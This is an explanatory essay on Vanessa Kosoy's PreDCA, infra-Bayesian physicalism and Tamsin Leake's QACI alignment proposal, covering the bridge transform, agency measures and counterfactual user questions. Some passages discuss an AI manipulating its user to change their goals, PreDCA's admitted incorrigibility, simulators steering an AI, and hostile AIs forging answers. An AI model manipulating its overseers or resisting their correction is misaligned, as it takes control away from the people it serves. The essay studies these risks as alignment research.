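# Tamsin Leake on Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA and infra-Bayesian physicalism

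## Kosoy's theory of agents inside the world, before August 2022

PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) is Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out who created it and then pursues that person's values. Tamsin Leake, who writes online as carado, published an explanation of it in August 2022. The proposal belongs to agent foundations, the part of AI alignment research that looks for mathematical definitions of agency, goals, counterfactuals and world models, so that people can prove statements about very capable AI. Most of the mathematics in PreDCA comes from an earlier theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), which treats an agent as one of the programs running in the physical world.

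Kosoy worked in software engineering for more than fifteen years and turned to alignment research around 2015. When she and Alexander Appel published IBP in late 2021, she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that did much of the early work in agent foundations. Leake is best known for QACI, an alternative to PreDCA that came some weeks after the explanation.

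Leake wrote the explanation as a participant in Refine, a three-month paid incubator in London that Adam Shimi ran at the AI safety company Conjecture. Refine was meant for people who wanted to start their own research directions instead of joining existing ones, though it set aside the first month for studying what others had tried. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* lists Kosoy as one of a handful of researchers the programme hoped to produce more of. Of the five people in the first cohort, two went on to pursue their own research directions, neither radically different from established approaches.

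### The agent outside its world

The usual mathematical model of an intelligent agent separates the agent from its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it, and the two interact in no other way. AIXI, the best-known idealised agent of this kind, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

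A physicist can write down a short theory of quantum fields, but that theory does not specify which camera an agent sees through. To predict the camera's pixels, the agent also needs a "bridge rule" that locates one particular computer in the universe and translates the state of the fields around it into pixel values. Kosoy called such a rule monstrous in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview with Daniel Filan for his alignment podcast AXRP. Because of the bridge rule, an agent that prefers short hypotheses has to use long ones, however simple the world is.

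In her example of what goes wrong, someone throws a towel over the robot's camera and every pixel turns black. The agent now has to take seriously the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant changes. No physicist would entertain this, but an agent that describes the world through its pixels can state "all pixels black" in very few bits, so the extra clause adds almost nothing to the length of the hypothesis.

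In a more worrying case, beings in some simpler universe simulate our AI and write its inputs in a place that is easy to describe in terms of their physics. "I am in that simulation" then needs a much shorter bridge rule than "I am a computer on Earth". If the rule is a hundred bits shorter, an agent that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit will favour the simulation by a factor of 2^100, and it will expect whatever the simulators want it to expect. One false prediction at the right moment could make it do something irreversible. The argument requires only that the simulation hypothesis is shorter by the agent's own measure, whether or not we actually live in a simulation.

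### Beliefs judged by their worst case

An agent inside the world also cannot hold a complete model of it, because the world contains the agent. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees assume that the truth, or something close to it, is among the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed before IBP, drops that assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, without ranking them by likelihood, and the agent picks the action whose worst expected result across the set is best.

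Suppose an agent sees one bit a day and knows the pattern on even days but nothing about odd days. On an odd day it can accept $4, or bet and receive $10 if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. A Bayesian who treats the odd bits as fair coin flips values the bet at $5 and takes it. If only a third of the odd bits are ones, the bet earns $3.33 on average, and a Bayesian with no other hypothesis about odd days never finds out. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps every probability of a 1, from 0 to 1, in its set. The bet is worthless if that probability is 0, so the agent takes the $4. If it later learns that the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the bet's worst-case expected value rises to $5 and it bets.

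Because of this pessimism, the agent's expected winnings cannot fall below the worst case it calculated, as long as the true distribution lies somewhere in the set. But the pessimism also makes the agent timid. If the odd bits had been nearly all ones, the ignorant agent would have passed up almost $6 each time. Averaging over the set would remove the timidity, but it would also bring back the Bayesian agent and its problem. Kosoy told Filan that a Bayesian with no correct hypothesis about the odd bits may also fail to learn the pattern in the even ones.

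IBP depends on Knightian uncertainty, in which the agent does not settle on a single probability.

### Finding the programs that the world runs

A hypothesis in IBP describes the world from no one's point of view. It has a set Φ of possible physical states, where a "state" can be an entire history of the universe. Φ can differ between hypotheses, so one may describe tennis balls and another quantum fields. The hypothesis also uses a set Γ of possible assignments of outputs to programs. A program may output 0 in one element of Γ and 1 in another, and the agent may not know which is correct. Some programs never halt, but each element of Γ still assigns them an output. This is harmless because nothing the agent sees could contradict it. The hypothesis, Θ, is an infra-Bayesian belief, a set of distributions over pairs of an output assignment and a physical state.

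Kosoy and Appel use the link between the two halves to define what it means for the universe to run a program. Under their definition, the universe is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

In a simple example, the world contains a robot and a program P that outputs 0 or 1. The robot goes left if P outputs 0 and right if P outputs 1, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. Θ is then the set of all distributions over two pairs, (0, left) and (1, right). To work out what would happen if P output 0, the agent keeps only the distributions that give no weight to output 1, and the robot goes left in all of them. If P output 1, the robot would go right. The two answers have no outcome in common, so P is running.

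If the wire between P and the robot is cut and a fair coin decides instead, the robot goes left half the time whatever P outputs, so nothing in the physical world is evidence that P is running. A faulty wire gives an intermediate result. If the robot goes left 90% of the time when P outputs 0 and 20% of the time when P outputs 1, the two distributions overlap by 0.2 on the left and 0.1 on the right. The total overlap is 0.3, so the probability that P is running is at least 0.7.

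The bridge transform turns this test into an operation on any Θ. It produces beliefs about triples (y, α, x), where y is the true assignment of outputs, x is the physical state, and α is the set of assignments that the physical facts leave open. The true assignment y always has to be in α. A belief about triples is admissible if it survives every attempt to tamper with the outputs: change y by any rule at all, discard the cases where the new y falls outside α, forget α, and what is left must still belong to Θ. (The distributions in Θ may add up to less than one, so discarding cases is allowed.)

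In the example of the robot with the working wire, the triple (0, {0, 1}, left) means that the robot has gone left but P's output is still open. If the 0 is changed to a 1, the new output is still in α, so the case stays and gives the pair (1, left). Θ excludes that pair, so the triple is inadmissible. The triple (0, {0}, left) passes this test because changing the output takes it outside α, which leaves no pair to conflict with Θ. The physical facts therefore allow only one value for P's output, which is the formal meaning of "P is running".

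The Knightian uncertainty is essential here. If the agent were certain that P outputs 0, every triple that left the output open would fail the same check, even with the wire cut, and P would count as running no matter what the robot did. Kosoy remarked that with ordinary probability distributions, more or less every program is always running, and that the universe, for example, is always running 2+2.

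The same test removes the need for a bridge rule. An agent can know its own source code, which is a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. To find out whether a hypothesis leads it to expect a red room, the agent considers this program with "red room" as the input and compares the world in which the program raises the left arm with the world in which it raises the right. If the two worlds differ, the universe is running the program on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room. The towel is no longer a problem either, because a law of physics that makes an exception for one camera is very long when the agent has to write it in terms of quantum fields.

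Because Φ varies from one hypothesis to the next, the agent cannot define its preferences over physical states. It defines them over which programs run and what they output. A physicalist paperclip maximiser, for instance, wants the universe to run computations of a physics that contains many paperclips, whether those paperclips are "real" or simulated. The number of copies of a computation does not matter to the agent either. Kosoy argued to Filan that nobody can say what separates one copy from two. For example, a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors might be running one copy or two.

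All of this is a set of definitions with good sanity checks. For example, Kosoy and Appel proved that, under suitable assumptions, policies keep the same scores when an ordinary agent-and-environment problem is translated into IBP. They did not prove a regret bound, which would limit how much the agent loses by having to learn which world it is in. Kosoy could only sketch to Filan what the simplest such result would look like, for an agent that can run an experiment to identify its universe without losing anything.

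### The monotonicity principle

In the example of the robot with the cut wire, the triple (0, {0, 1}, left) can now carry half the weight and (0, {0, 1}, right) the other half, so it is possible that P is not running. But (0, {0}, left) and (0, {0}, right) are admissible too, for the same reason as before. An IBP agent can never be sure that a program is not running, although it can be sure that one is.

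Kosoy and Appel require that the agent's loss never go up when more computations run, and they named this requirement the monotonicity principle. Kosoy's justification is that any description of the world might be coarse. There could be some finer structure below quantum fields that runs extra programs, and the agent has no grounds for excluding it. An agent that reasons from the worst case must then assume that any program it dislikes is already running. No action can improve on that, so the dislike never affects a decision.

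If an agent cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room, the principle makes having neither experience the worst outcome and having both the best, with having only one in between. More generally, under the principle, the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world never makes things worse, whatever happens in it. A selfish agent that follows the principle considers its own death the worst outcome.

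About a year after publication, Kosoy still called the clash with human preferences "the strongest objection" to the formalism. People can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, but a theory meant to let an AI represent what its user wants cannot express that judgment. Kosoy and Appel had suggested several possible answers. Humans might not be physicalist agents and might need a different theory. Or perhaps nobody is ever certain that death is the end, and what looks like a preference for death over suffering is really a belief about what follows. The formalism might also be wrong, or perhaps people should simply accept the conclusion. Kosoy said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

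She and Appel also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI that served a monotone version of its user's preferences would go wrong when it had to choose between the end of everything and something worse, and they reasoned that a great deal must already have gone wrong by then. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* has a less exotic case. An agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already hold countless copies of the same torture. If copies add little, one more makes almost no difference. The agent assumes there are no hidden copies of the ice cream, because the ice cream is good, so it accepts the trade. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism alone does not lead to this conclusion,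 which also needs the assumption that anything might be running somewhere. IBP makes that assumption because it keeps beliefs consistent when the agent moves to a finer description of the world. She conjectured that this consistency matters for learning, and said that nobody yet knew whether it was necessary. Her reply is a fair defense of infra-Bayesianism, but an agent following IBP as it stood in 2022 would still accept the trade.

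*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, later removed the monotonicity restriction by defining a "conservative" bridge transform. It starts from the admissible beliefs in which as little as possible is running, so an agent that uses it can conclude that a program is not running and prefer that it not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a very similar change in 2021. They saw it as an easy way to escape monotonicity, but it breaks the consistency they wanted, and they expected that to hurt the agent's ability to learn. The 2025 paper shows the inconsistency with a small example. An agent with no idea how P relates to physics becomes confident that P is not running. If it then narrows its belief to "P outputs 1", it has to conclude that P is running, which it had just ruled out. Whether this harms learning is still unknown, because IBP still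 had no learning theory in 2025. The change came too late for Leake, who was explaining a proposal built on the monotone version.

### Running a program or knowing its output

Later in 2022 Martín Soto, who had written his own summary of PreDCA, objected that the test does not really find the programs that the universe runs. Suppose one program searches for a proof that some formal system is contradictory, and another searches for a model of the system, which would show that it is consistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail. A computer runs only the search for a model. Had the search for a contradiction turned out differently, the search for a model would have too, and the computer's screen would show something else. The IBP test therefore counts both programs as running, although only one is on the computer. The test detects whether the physical world contains information about a program's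 output.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* openly accepts this reading. In its example, 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid are enough to make the universe compute 7×9. This is harmless for arithmetic, but Soto worried about what it implied for people and gave Kosoy an example. One program searches for a model, as before. Another simulates a room in which a human gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and outputs only whether the human screamed. The two outputs are linked in the same way, so a machine that runs only the logical search would seem to bring a suffering human into existence.

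Kosoy answered that a simulated human involves a great many computations, including everything the person thinks and does along the way, and that all of these affect a world in which the simulation really takes place. The logical search fixes only a single bit, whether there was a scream. The bridge transform's output will include that bit but not the rest, so there is no human. Soto accepted this. Kosoy's answer implies that he was right about single outputs, and that IBP can recognise a person only by a large bundle of computations. She did not specify how large the bundle has to be. In the same exchange she allowed that a simulation might contain only a version of the AI's user too coarse-grained to register as an agent, and said that handling such cases would probably take more mathematics.

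## Leake's explanation of PreDCA in August 2022

Kosoy presented PreDCA in a recorded talk, and Leake wrote an explanation of its formulas based on that talk. Leake said the proposal offers "a very promising perspective".

Leake starts with a way to measure how well a program pursues a goal. The AI uses this measure to find the agents in its world, then works out which ones affect which others. It looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, picks out its user, and discards hypotheses about the world that look like traps. Finally, it maximises the combined utility under the remaining hypotheses. All of this depends on a list of running programs, which comes from the bridge transform.

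### Measuring agency and inferring goals

An agent here is a program G. Its policy, G*, specifies what it would do after every possible history of observations. To measure how well G serves a utility function U, draw a policy π at random and ask how likely it is to do at least as well as the agent's own:

g(G|U) = −log Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

With logarithms to base 2, g is measured in bits. It is 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent's, and about 20 if one in a million does.

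Leake's formula agrees with the definition that Kosoy and Appel published, which uses losses instead of utilities. Leake's prose, however, has "worse" where the formula has "at least as good", which reverses the measure. Nearly all random policies do worse than an excellent agent's policy, so by that wording the probability would be close to 1 and g close to 0.

*Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*, by a team in the SERI MATS training programme, makes a smaller mistake at the same point by describing the random policy as "better", which leaves out ties. If a utility function gives every outcome the same score, no policy is strictly better than any other, so every program, even one that does nothing, would count as infinitely intelligent, whereas g is 0 when ties are included.

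The second formula runs in the other direction, from a program to what it wants:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. By the definition of g, the denominator equals 2^(−g), and dividing by 2^(−g) is the same as multiplying by 2^g. The formula therefore becomes

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(g − K(U))

Each candidate goal has a score, g − K(U), and every extra bit of score doubles the goal's probability. A goal scores well if it is short to state and the agent is unusually good at achieving it.

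Soto used a shopping example in his summary of PreDCA. Alice picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. She may want exactly that sequence, or she may want red things. Suppose she makes four choices among sixteen kinds of produce, four of them red. There are 2^16 possible sequences. Only one matches the exact list, so g is 16 for that goal, but writing the list down also takes about 16 bits, which leaves a score of about 0. One sequence in 2^8 is all red, so g is 8 for the simpler goal. If describing "red" takes 3 bits, the simpler goal scores higher, at 5.

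The formulas take the agent's beliefs as given. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may like umbrellas or may expect rain, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which. Kosoy's 2023 update on her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, has a version of the measure that searches for goals and beliefs together and penalises the complexity of both.

### Acting exactly like this brain

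A reader objected in the comments that the formula could favour the absurd goal "act exactly like this brain", which everyone achieves perfectly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had used similar reasoning to argue that behaviour alone can never reveal what someone values.

Suppose a person's entire behaviour is encoded in 1,000 bits, and a random policy sets each bit by flipping a fair coin. Only one policy in 2^1000 acts exactly like the person's brain, so g is 1,000. If a 400-bit program can reproduce the brain's behaviour, the absurd goal scores 1,000 − 400 = 600. A plain goal, such as keeping one's family safe, might need only 50 bits. If a fraction 2^−300 of policies do at least as well at it as the person does, g is 300 and the plain goal scores 300 − 50 = 250, which makes the absurd goal 2^350 times as probable.

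Alice's exact list gained nothing because it took as many bits to write down as it determined. A brain's behaviour has patterns, so 400 bits are enough to determine 1,000 bits of it, and the absurd goal gains the 600-bit difference.

But Kosoy does not assume, as the objection does, that all policies are equally likely. She and Appel left the distribution over policies open in their definition and suggested a simplicity prior, which favours policies with short programs. In the version of the measure closest to Leake's formula, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses such a prior, which gives a policy π a weight of roughly 2^(−K(π)).

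This limits g because the agent's own policy always does at least as well as itself. The probability in the formula is therefore at least that policy's weight, 2^(−K(G*)), so g is at most K(G*), up to a constant. In the example, g is at most 400 and the absurd goal takes about 400 bits to state, so its score falls from 600 to about 0. Kosoy gives the same reason for rejecting goals of this kind. The plain goal keeps its score of 250 if the policies that do at least as well at it still have a total weight of about 2^−300.

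That last condition may not hold. A very short program can often do well at a plain goal by searching through all policies and following the best one for that goal. The program needs the goal's 50 bits plus some bits for the beliefs and the search routine. If those come to another 30, the policy has a weight of at least 2^−80, g can be no more than 80, and the plain goal's score drops from 250 to 30 or less. Kosoy noticed this problem in an earlier note and proposed penalising policies for computing time and memory as well as length. She then saw a way around it for idealised agents. If the agent's beliefs are a Solomonoff prior, which covers every computable world and which no program can compute exactly, no short program can carry out the search. Real agents can compute their beliefs, so the penalty for computation is still needed for them.

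The simplicity prior also does not separate a person's values from their mistakes. Suppose a person pursues the plain goal with a systematic bias, which lowers g to 200 and the score to 150. A second candidate goal treats the bias as something the person wants. It takes 20 more bits to describe, but the person is better at achieving it, so g is 260 and the score is 190. The formula therefore counts the mistake as a value. Soto suggested that simpler utility functions would tend to leave out biases, because biases are supposedly more complex. Some are, but including a short, regular bias in the goal can raise g by more than the number of bits it adds to the description.

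Kosoy accepts that a utility function is somewhat ambiguous when g is finite, as it is for any human. She hopes the ambiguity shrinks as g grows. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, the two must agree locally up to a change of scale and zero point. According to a later edit, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may hold. When the SERI MATS team proposed to study the inference formula, she told them it was "just my best guess after thinking for a short time". She was more confident in the definition of g.

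### From running programs to the user

With these formulas, the AI can check which of the programs that run under a given hypothesis are agents. This avoids the problem of deciding where a person begins and ends, which any AI that learns values by watching people faces. The person's outputs might be muscle movements or signals at the edge of the brain, and an AI with sensors on the muscles might learn to care about the sensors. In PreDCA the person is a program, which also determines what the person would have done in situations that never came up. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she did not know how this would work in practice for humans.

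Kosoy tests whether one agent influences another by imagining that the first takes a random action and measuring how much the second agent's observations reveal about it. If Alice presses one of two keys at random, Bob's observations carry one bit of information about her action if he sees the letter on a screen, and none if he is out of the room. Kosoy also sketched a definition that applies the bridge transform twice. The first pass finds which facts about programs show up in the physical world, and the second treats those facts as the physical world and finds the programs they depend on.

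In Kosoy's definition, an agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have followed some policy under which the AI's source code would never have run. The AI's programmers qualify, as does an electrician who could have cut the power. Many people who are now dead also qualify, and perhaps some earlier hominids.

Kosoy herself pointed out a gap in the definition. If H is certain to build the AI under a hypothesis, then supposing otherwise contradicts the hypothesis and gives no basis for further reasoning. The definition could therefore miss the most obvious precursor. She proposed also applying the supposition to vaguer versions of the hypothesis, hoping that some would leave open whether H builds the AI. Possible gaps in this definition come first in her list of the protocol's weaknesses.

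In Kosoy's first outline, the AI served all the human precursors together. She later added a way to single out the user, based on how quickly influence travels from the AI to a person and back. Suppose the user answers the AI's first message within ten seconds, while an engineer reads the log the next morning and changes a setting. If the AI looks only at its first minute, only the user has both been influenced by it and influenced it back. The AI can then choose the precursor with the strongest two-way link. It has to choose from the precursors, because otherwise it could create a new agent and make that its user.

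### A user from before the AI

An AI that serves whatever its user currently wants has a reason to change the user. If the user wants to end malaria, it may be easier to make them want something else that is easier to achieve. PreDCA removes this incentive. The AI identifies its user through their early contact, but it takes the utility function from the user as they were before it could affect them. Making the user stop caring about malaria wouldn't help the AI if the original user wanted people to stop dying of it, because the AI would still judge the result by the original utility function.

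The same goes for agents that come into being later. A program whose existence depends on what the AI does never counts as a precursor, so the AI cannot gain by creating people who are easy to please.

This does not forbid the AI from changing or even killing the user. The user is protected only to the extent that their earlier utility function values their survival and freedom from interference, and that the AI has inferred that function correctly. Kosoy lists the design's "inherent incorrigibility" as one of its weaknesses. Once the AI is confident about who its user is and what they want, it defers to the living person only as much as the inferred function requires.

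The AI also has to reconstruct a past it never saw. A reader of Soto's summary asked what would happen if someone destroyed or faked the evidence. Soto replied that tampering leaves physical traces, which a sufficiently capable AI would notice, and that an AI too weak to model the past would probably be too weak to be dangerous. When the reader asked whether enough traces would always survive, Soto conceded that a physical limit on recovering the past might make PreDCA slightly more dangerous in very capable systems.

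### Suspect hypotheses and the combined goal

The AI goes through these steps for every hypothesis it considers, including any in which it is in a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation could have chosen not to, so they are a precursor too. In Kosoy's outline, the AI discards a hypothesis if any precursor in it is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

For this the AI needs a classifier. Kosoy suggested building one from the computing resources each agent seems to use, a rough model of the human brain, and g. She had no concrete plan for the classifier because it needs knowledge from outside computer science. Soto's *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* also lists classification among the parts that need more ideas. The simplest version of PreDCA in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, where it is called Physicalist Superimitation, drops the classifier and discards only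 hypotheses with no user or more than one.

The remaining hypotheses may disagree about who the user is and what they want. The simplest rule is to weight each user's utility by the probability of the hypothesis and maximise the total. But utility functions have no common unit. Suppose one user has a probability of 0.9 and a utility scale from 0 to 1, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a scale from 0 to 100. Completely satisfying the first adds 0.9 to the total and completely satisfying the second adds 10, so the rule favours the second user despite the lower probability.

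Kosoy wrote in her outline that the AI would somehow normalise the functions or let the hypotheses vote on a policy. In 2023 she added a round of Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over a fallback policy. If the fallback is fixed, rescaling one user's function multiplies the product by the same factor for every policy, so the same policy wins. But rescaling can change the fallback, because the AI chooses it by the weighted total.

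All of this specifies what the AI should maximise, but not how to compute it. Kosoy expected the algorithms to come only after much more theoretical work.

### How well the explanation works

Leake's account is most useful as a compact set of definitions that a mathematically confident reader can check. It explains less well why the definitions take the form they do. Leake admitted to being unclear on infra-distributions, the sets of probability distributions that IBP uses. The protocol depends on them because without them the bridge transform cannot separate running programs from the rest, and the AI could not find its user.

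One of Leake's examples also suggests more than the theory could do at the time. In it, the test for running programs makes it possible to detect suffering. The test can detect a suffering mind, but the monotonicity principle prevented the AI from preferring a world without that mind, so the AI could not represent a user's wish for less suffering.

A related worry in Soto's critique is that IBP doesn't count how many copies of a computation are running, while many users feel that two people suffering is worse than one, even if the two are identical. Soto expected that such intuitions might also cause errors when the AI infers what its user wants.

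Soto wrote his own summary partly because he found Leake's "still too mathy and disconnected". He left out the formulas, assumed no knowledge of infra-Bayesianism, and explained how PreDCA would deal with problems alignment researchers were already discussing. His version is much easier to follow, but readers cannot use it to check the brain objection, because that objection depends on the exact inference formula and the prior over policies.

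Neither account made clear how much PreDCA depends on mathematics that did not exist yet. One reader of Soto's summary was surprised to learn that the protocol assumes a future learning theory with provable guarantees. Soto agreed that this central piece was missing and that the public material on PreDCA had not explained this well enough.

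## QACI as Leake's alternative, from late 2022

PreDCA has to pick the right program out of a human brain and then infer the right goal from that program's behaviour. Some weeks after explaining the proposal, Leake wrote that it was hard to predict whether the mathematics would capture a part of the user's mind whose values we would want. Leake also wanted more assurance that the search would not select a nearby fly or the process of evolution.

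Leake's alternative, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), defines the AI's goal by how a past user would have answered a question that nobody actually asked.

### A gigabyte of noise

Leake explained the mechanism with an example user called Cindy. A program turns input from her webcam and other sources into a gigabyte of random data and opens this file, the "question", on her screen. Cindy has a fixed period, a day in the first version and about a week in a later one, to send back a file of her own, the "answer". The AI starts only after she has sent it. Its goal is to maximise whatever utility function she would have sent back if the question file had instead read "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough spaces to fill a gigabyte.

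Cindy knows how the scheme works, so she would recognise such a file if she saw one. In reality she only sees noise, and the AI has to work out what she would have written. A gigabyte of noise is 8 billion random bits, and the same sequence is very unlikely to turn up anywhere else, so the file identifies one computer at one time and the person sitting at it. Once the AI knows who Cindy is, it can learn about her in other ways, such as talking to her or scanning her brain.

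The AI has no reason to manipulate Cindy, because it cannot change what she would have written the week before it started. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, credits PreDCA with this idea of a user fixed in the past. (The dialogue borrows characters from an anime series, and one of them, Ritsuko, presents the plan.)

A week is too short to write down human values in formal mathematics, but Cindy doesn't have to finish, because her answer can be a mathematical expression that contains another question to herself. The first imagined Cindy writes some ideas into a new question file. The second has lived the same life up to that morning and remembers nothing of the first, but she can read the notes, improve them and pass them on. Eventually one of them answers with an agreed phrase meaning that she is done, followed by a formal definition of the goal. Leake's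 first post suggested that this definition might be "a highly refined version of PreDCA".

The notes can include software, since a gigabyte has room for it. Cindy can also ask for fifty separate chains of herself, each starting from a different prompt, and one more to read all the results. She can also request the result of an enormous calculation and have it inserted into the next question.

The AI only has to guess the final result well enough to act, without running the whole process, and it can simulate Cindy closely or roughly as needed. Leake hoped that the AI would be careful even before it had a good guess, because Cindy would probably dislike serious damage whatever goal she settles on. One commenter doubted this, and another worried that the AI might be so cautious that it never did anything. Leake's hope depends on the AI's first guesses about Cindy being roughly right.

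Small risks also add up over a long chain. One commenter imagined Cindy being hit by a truck, or dropping a coffee cup on the keyboard and sending nonsense that the AI reads as a command. If each interval has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a chain of a million intervals has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. Leake proposed asking a thousand Cindys slightly different versions of each question and ignoring missing or garbled answers. This handles accidents, which would rarely strike most of the thousand at once. But if someone launched a hostile AI during a simulated interval, that AI could write the answers itself. Leake conceded that the thousand Cindys probably wouldn't help there, and the dialogue lists the problem as unsolved.

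### Values the user writes down

QACI keeps PreDCA's past user, its counterfactual questions about a world seen from outside, and its idea of expressing the AI's goal as mathematics. It drops the measure of agency g, the inference of a utility function from behaviour, and the classification of precursors. QACI searches the world for a string of bits rather than for a program that behaves like an agent, as PreDCA does. Information theory at least gives a way to calculate how unlikely a copy of that string is to appear by chance.

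The change matters most for the user's values. In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Soto worried that the protocol would point the AI at "extremely messy patterns and behaviors". He thought human biases might be so numerous and systematic that even a very good theory couldn't separate widely shared values from the quirks of one civilisation. Under Leake's formula for inferring goals, a short, regular bias can count as something the person wants, but Cindy can recognise the bias as a mistake and leave it out of her answer.

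Soto also expected PreDCA to leave "an indelible fingerprint on the future", even if the inferred goal left most decisions to later generations. Kosoy replied that she did not consider this kind of lock-in a meaningful concern. Soto took her to mean that the user's present preferences can include humanity's long-term flourishing. Much the same view appears in Leake's dialogue, where a reasonable user would not demand that everyone watch the most popular television show of 2023, but might well want to lock in people's ability to keep reflecting on their values. Cindy can write down that preference deliberately, whereas PreDCA has to infer it from her past behaviour.

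But QACI relies heavily on the reflection of the person at the computer. One commenter on Leake's work was uncomfortable with an AI maximising even their own considered values, because a person given control of the universe may want different things than they do in ordinary life. They preferred to point the AI at a social process that most people could justifiably trust. Leake's first post had allowed for many intervals with different people working together, which would help, although somebody would still have to choose the people.

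### From infra-Bayesian physicalism to ordinary probability

In the first QACI post, Leake wrote that the AI would reason about counterfactuals "possibly using infra-bayesian physicalism". Leake soon dropped the theory from the proposal. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, each hypothesis is a program that computes a world, and simpler programs get more weight, much as in a Solomonoff prior.

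In June 2023, Leake and Julia Persson, who worked together at the alignment organisation Orthogonal, published a fuller version of QACI in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Their mathematics has no infra-Bayesian element. It uses single probability distributions, without Knightian uncertainty or a bridge transform, and generates possible worlds by running a universal quantum computer from different starting states. The closest link to infra-Bayesianism is a tentative suggestion to combine the possible answers with a bargaining method by Appel, who writes as Diffractor.

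Leake had reservations about IBP but did not argue that it was wrong. In the dialogue, Ritsuko says that the new "bayesianism" has "concerning philosophical ramifications", which may be only temporary, but she doesn't specify them. The monotonicity principle is an obvious candidate. She also doesn't expect Kosoy's agenda to deliver soon enough, and she wants a "minimum viable world-saving machine" without first building a whole theory of intelligence.

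Without IBP, QACI isn't bound by the monotonicity principle, so Cindy can write a goal that ranks terrible suffering as worse than nothing at all. But QACI then needs a bridge rule again, to locate Cindy's file in the physical state of one computer's memory.

### Finding the file

Leake and Persson search over pairs of programs. The first, f, splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, which they call τ. The second, g, puts the world back together with a different file in the same place:

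f(world) = (file, τ)

g(new file, τ) = new world

Suppose the whole world is the string 10110010 and the file is 110. One possible f reads the third, fourth and fifth bits. To insert the file 001 instead, g writes it in the same three places and produces 10001010. f must read back any file that g inserts. This rules out a program that ignores the world and always prints 110, because it would still print 110 after the change.

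A program could cheat in a subtler way and still pass the test, by reading the last three bits, 010, and flipping the first of them to get 110. It would read and write new files consistently, but in the wrong place. Such a program has to store a list of the bits to flip, which takes three bits here and about 8 billion for a random gigabyte. Longer programs get exponentially less weight, so the file has to be both large and random to make the weight of these programs negligible.

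Each pair of programs then gets a weight of roughly

simplicity of f and g × shared past / running time

The middle factor measures how much history the altered world shares with the original, so it favours changes that replace the file without changing the past. Randomness may help here too. Leake noted that if the file comes from quantum randomness, inserting another question might just mean looking at another branch of the quantum multiverse, where the same process produced different bits.

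Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked Leake what would happen if the counterfactuals were badly defined. Leake answered that they might be wrong but would not be undefined. Demski suggested that the AI should stay uncertain about which definition of a counterfactual is right and be guided by how humans would want it to reason. Leake thought an accurate definition would be enough. But if the formula's definition is inaccurate, a better guess at the formula's value won't correct that definition.

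The imagined answer needs an identifying mark, since nobody knows in advance what Cindy would write. Without one, any string in the imagined future could count as her answer, and the easiest strings to find would get the most weight. Leake and Persson require a signature of about two billion bits, calculated from the question and the answer. The calculation must take too much computation for the AI to do, even with very clever tricks, but little enough for people to do outside it. They assumed such a function exists and suggested it might need a quantum computer while the AI runs on an ordinary one.

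Two more large files, containing material such as a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code, help single out our world. One dates from before the question and the other from after it but before the AI's launch, which places the question in the AI's past.

The search will still give some weight to wrong locations, so the AI averages over all locations. Suppose 40% of the weight falls on the real Cindy and 60% on locations that yield garbage. The garbage doesn't favour any particular action, so Cindy's answer determines what the AI does. But if a hostile AI planted those other locations, they can all favour the same action and outweigh her answer.

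All of this starts from the beginning of the universe. *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning* argues that such a simulation is too noisy to work with, and recommends starting from a bounded patch of spacetime. It calls Leake's plan for finding the AI and its user a starting point that underestimates some problems. The dialogue contains a partial answer, which is that anyone can sensibly guess whether a friend is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle without computing the history of the universe. This is a fair reply about the amount of computation needed, but it doesn't show that the mathematics, computed exactly, would put most of its weight on Cindy.

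### Simulated users and forged files

Both proposals are vulnerable to the hypothesis that the AI lives in a simulation run by someone who wants to steer it. Soto worried mainly that PreDCA's AI must search an enormous space of hypotheses and then prune the malign ones. He doubted that a model of human cognition would help, since attackers could resemble humans as closely as they needed to.

Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such a model necessary. In her newer version, every agent whose two-way link with the AI is fast enough counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user. Soto suggested that a simulator could slow the simulation down and respond to the AI faster than the real user. If the limit were a minute and the real user answered in ten seconds, both would count as users, so the AI would discard the hypothesis.

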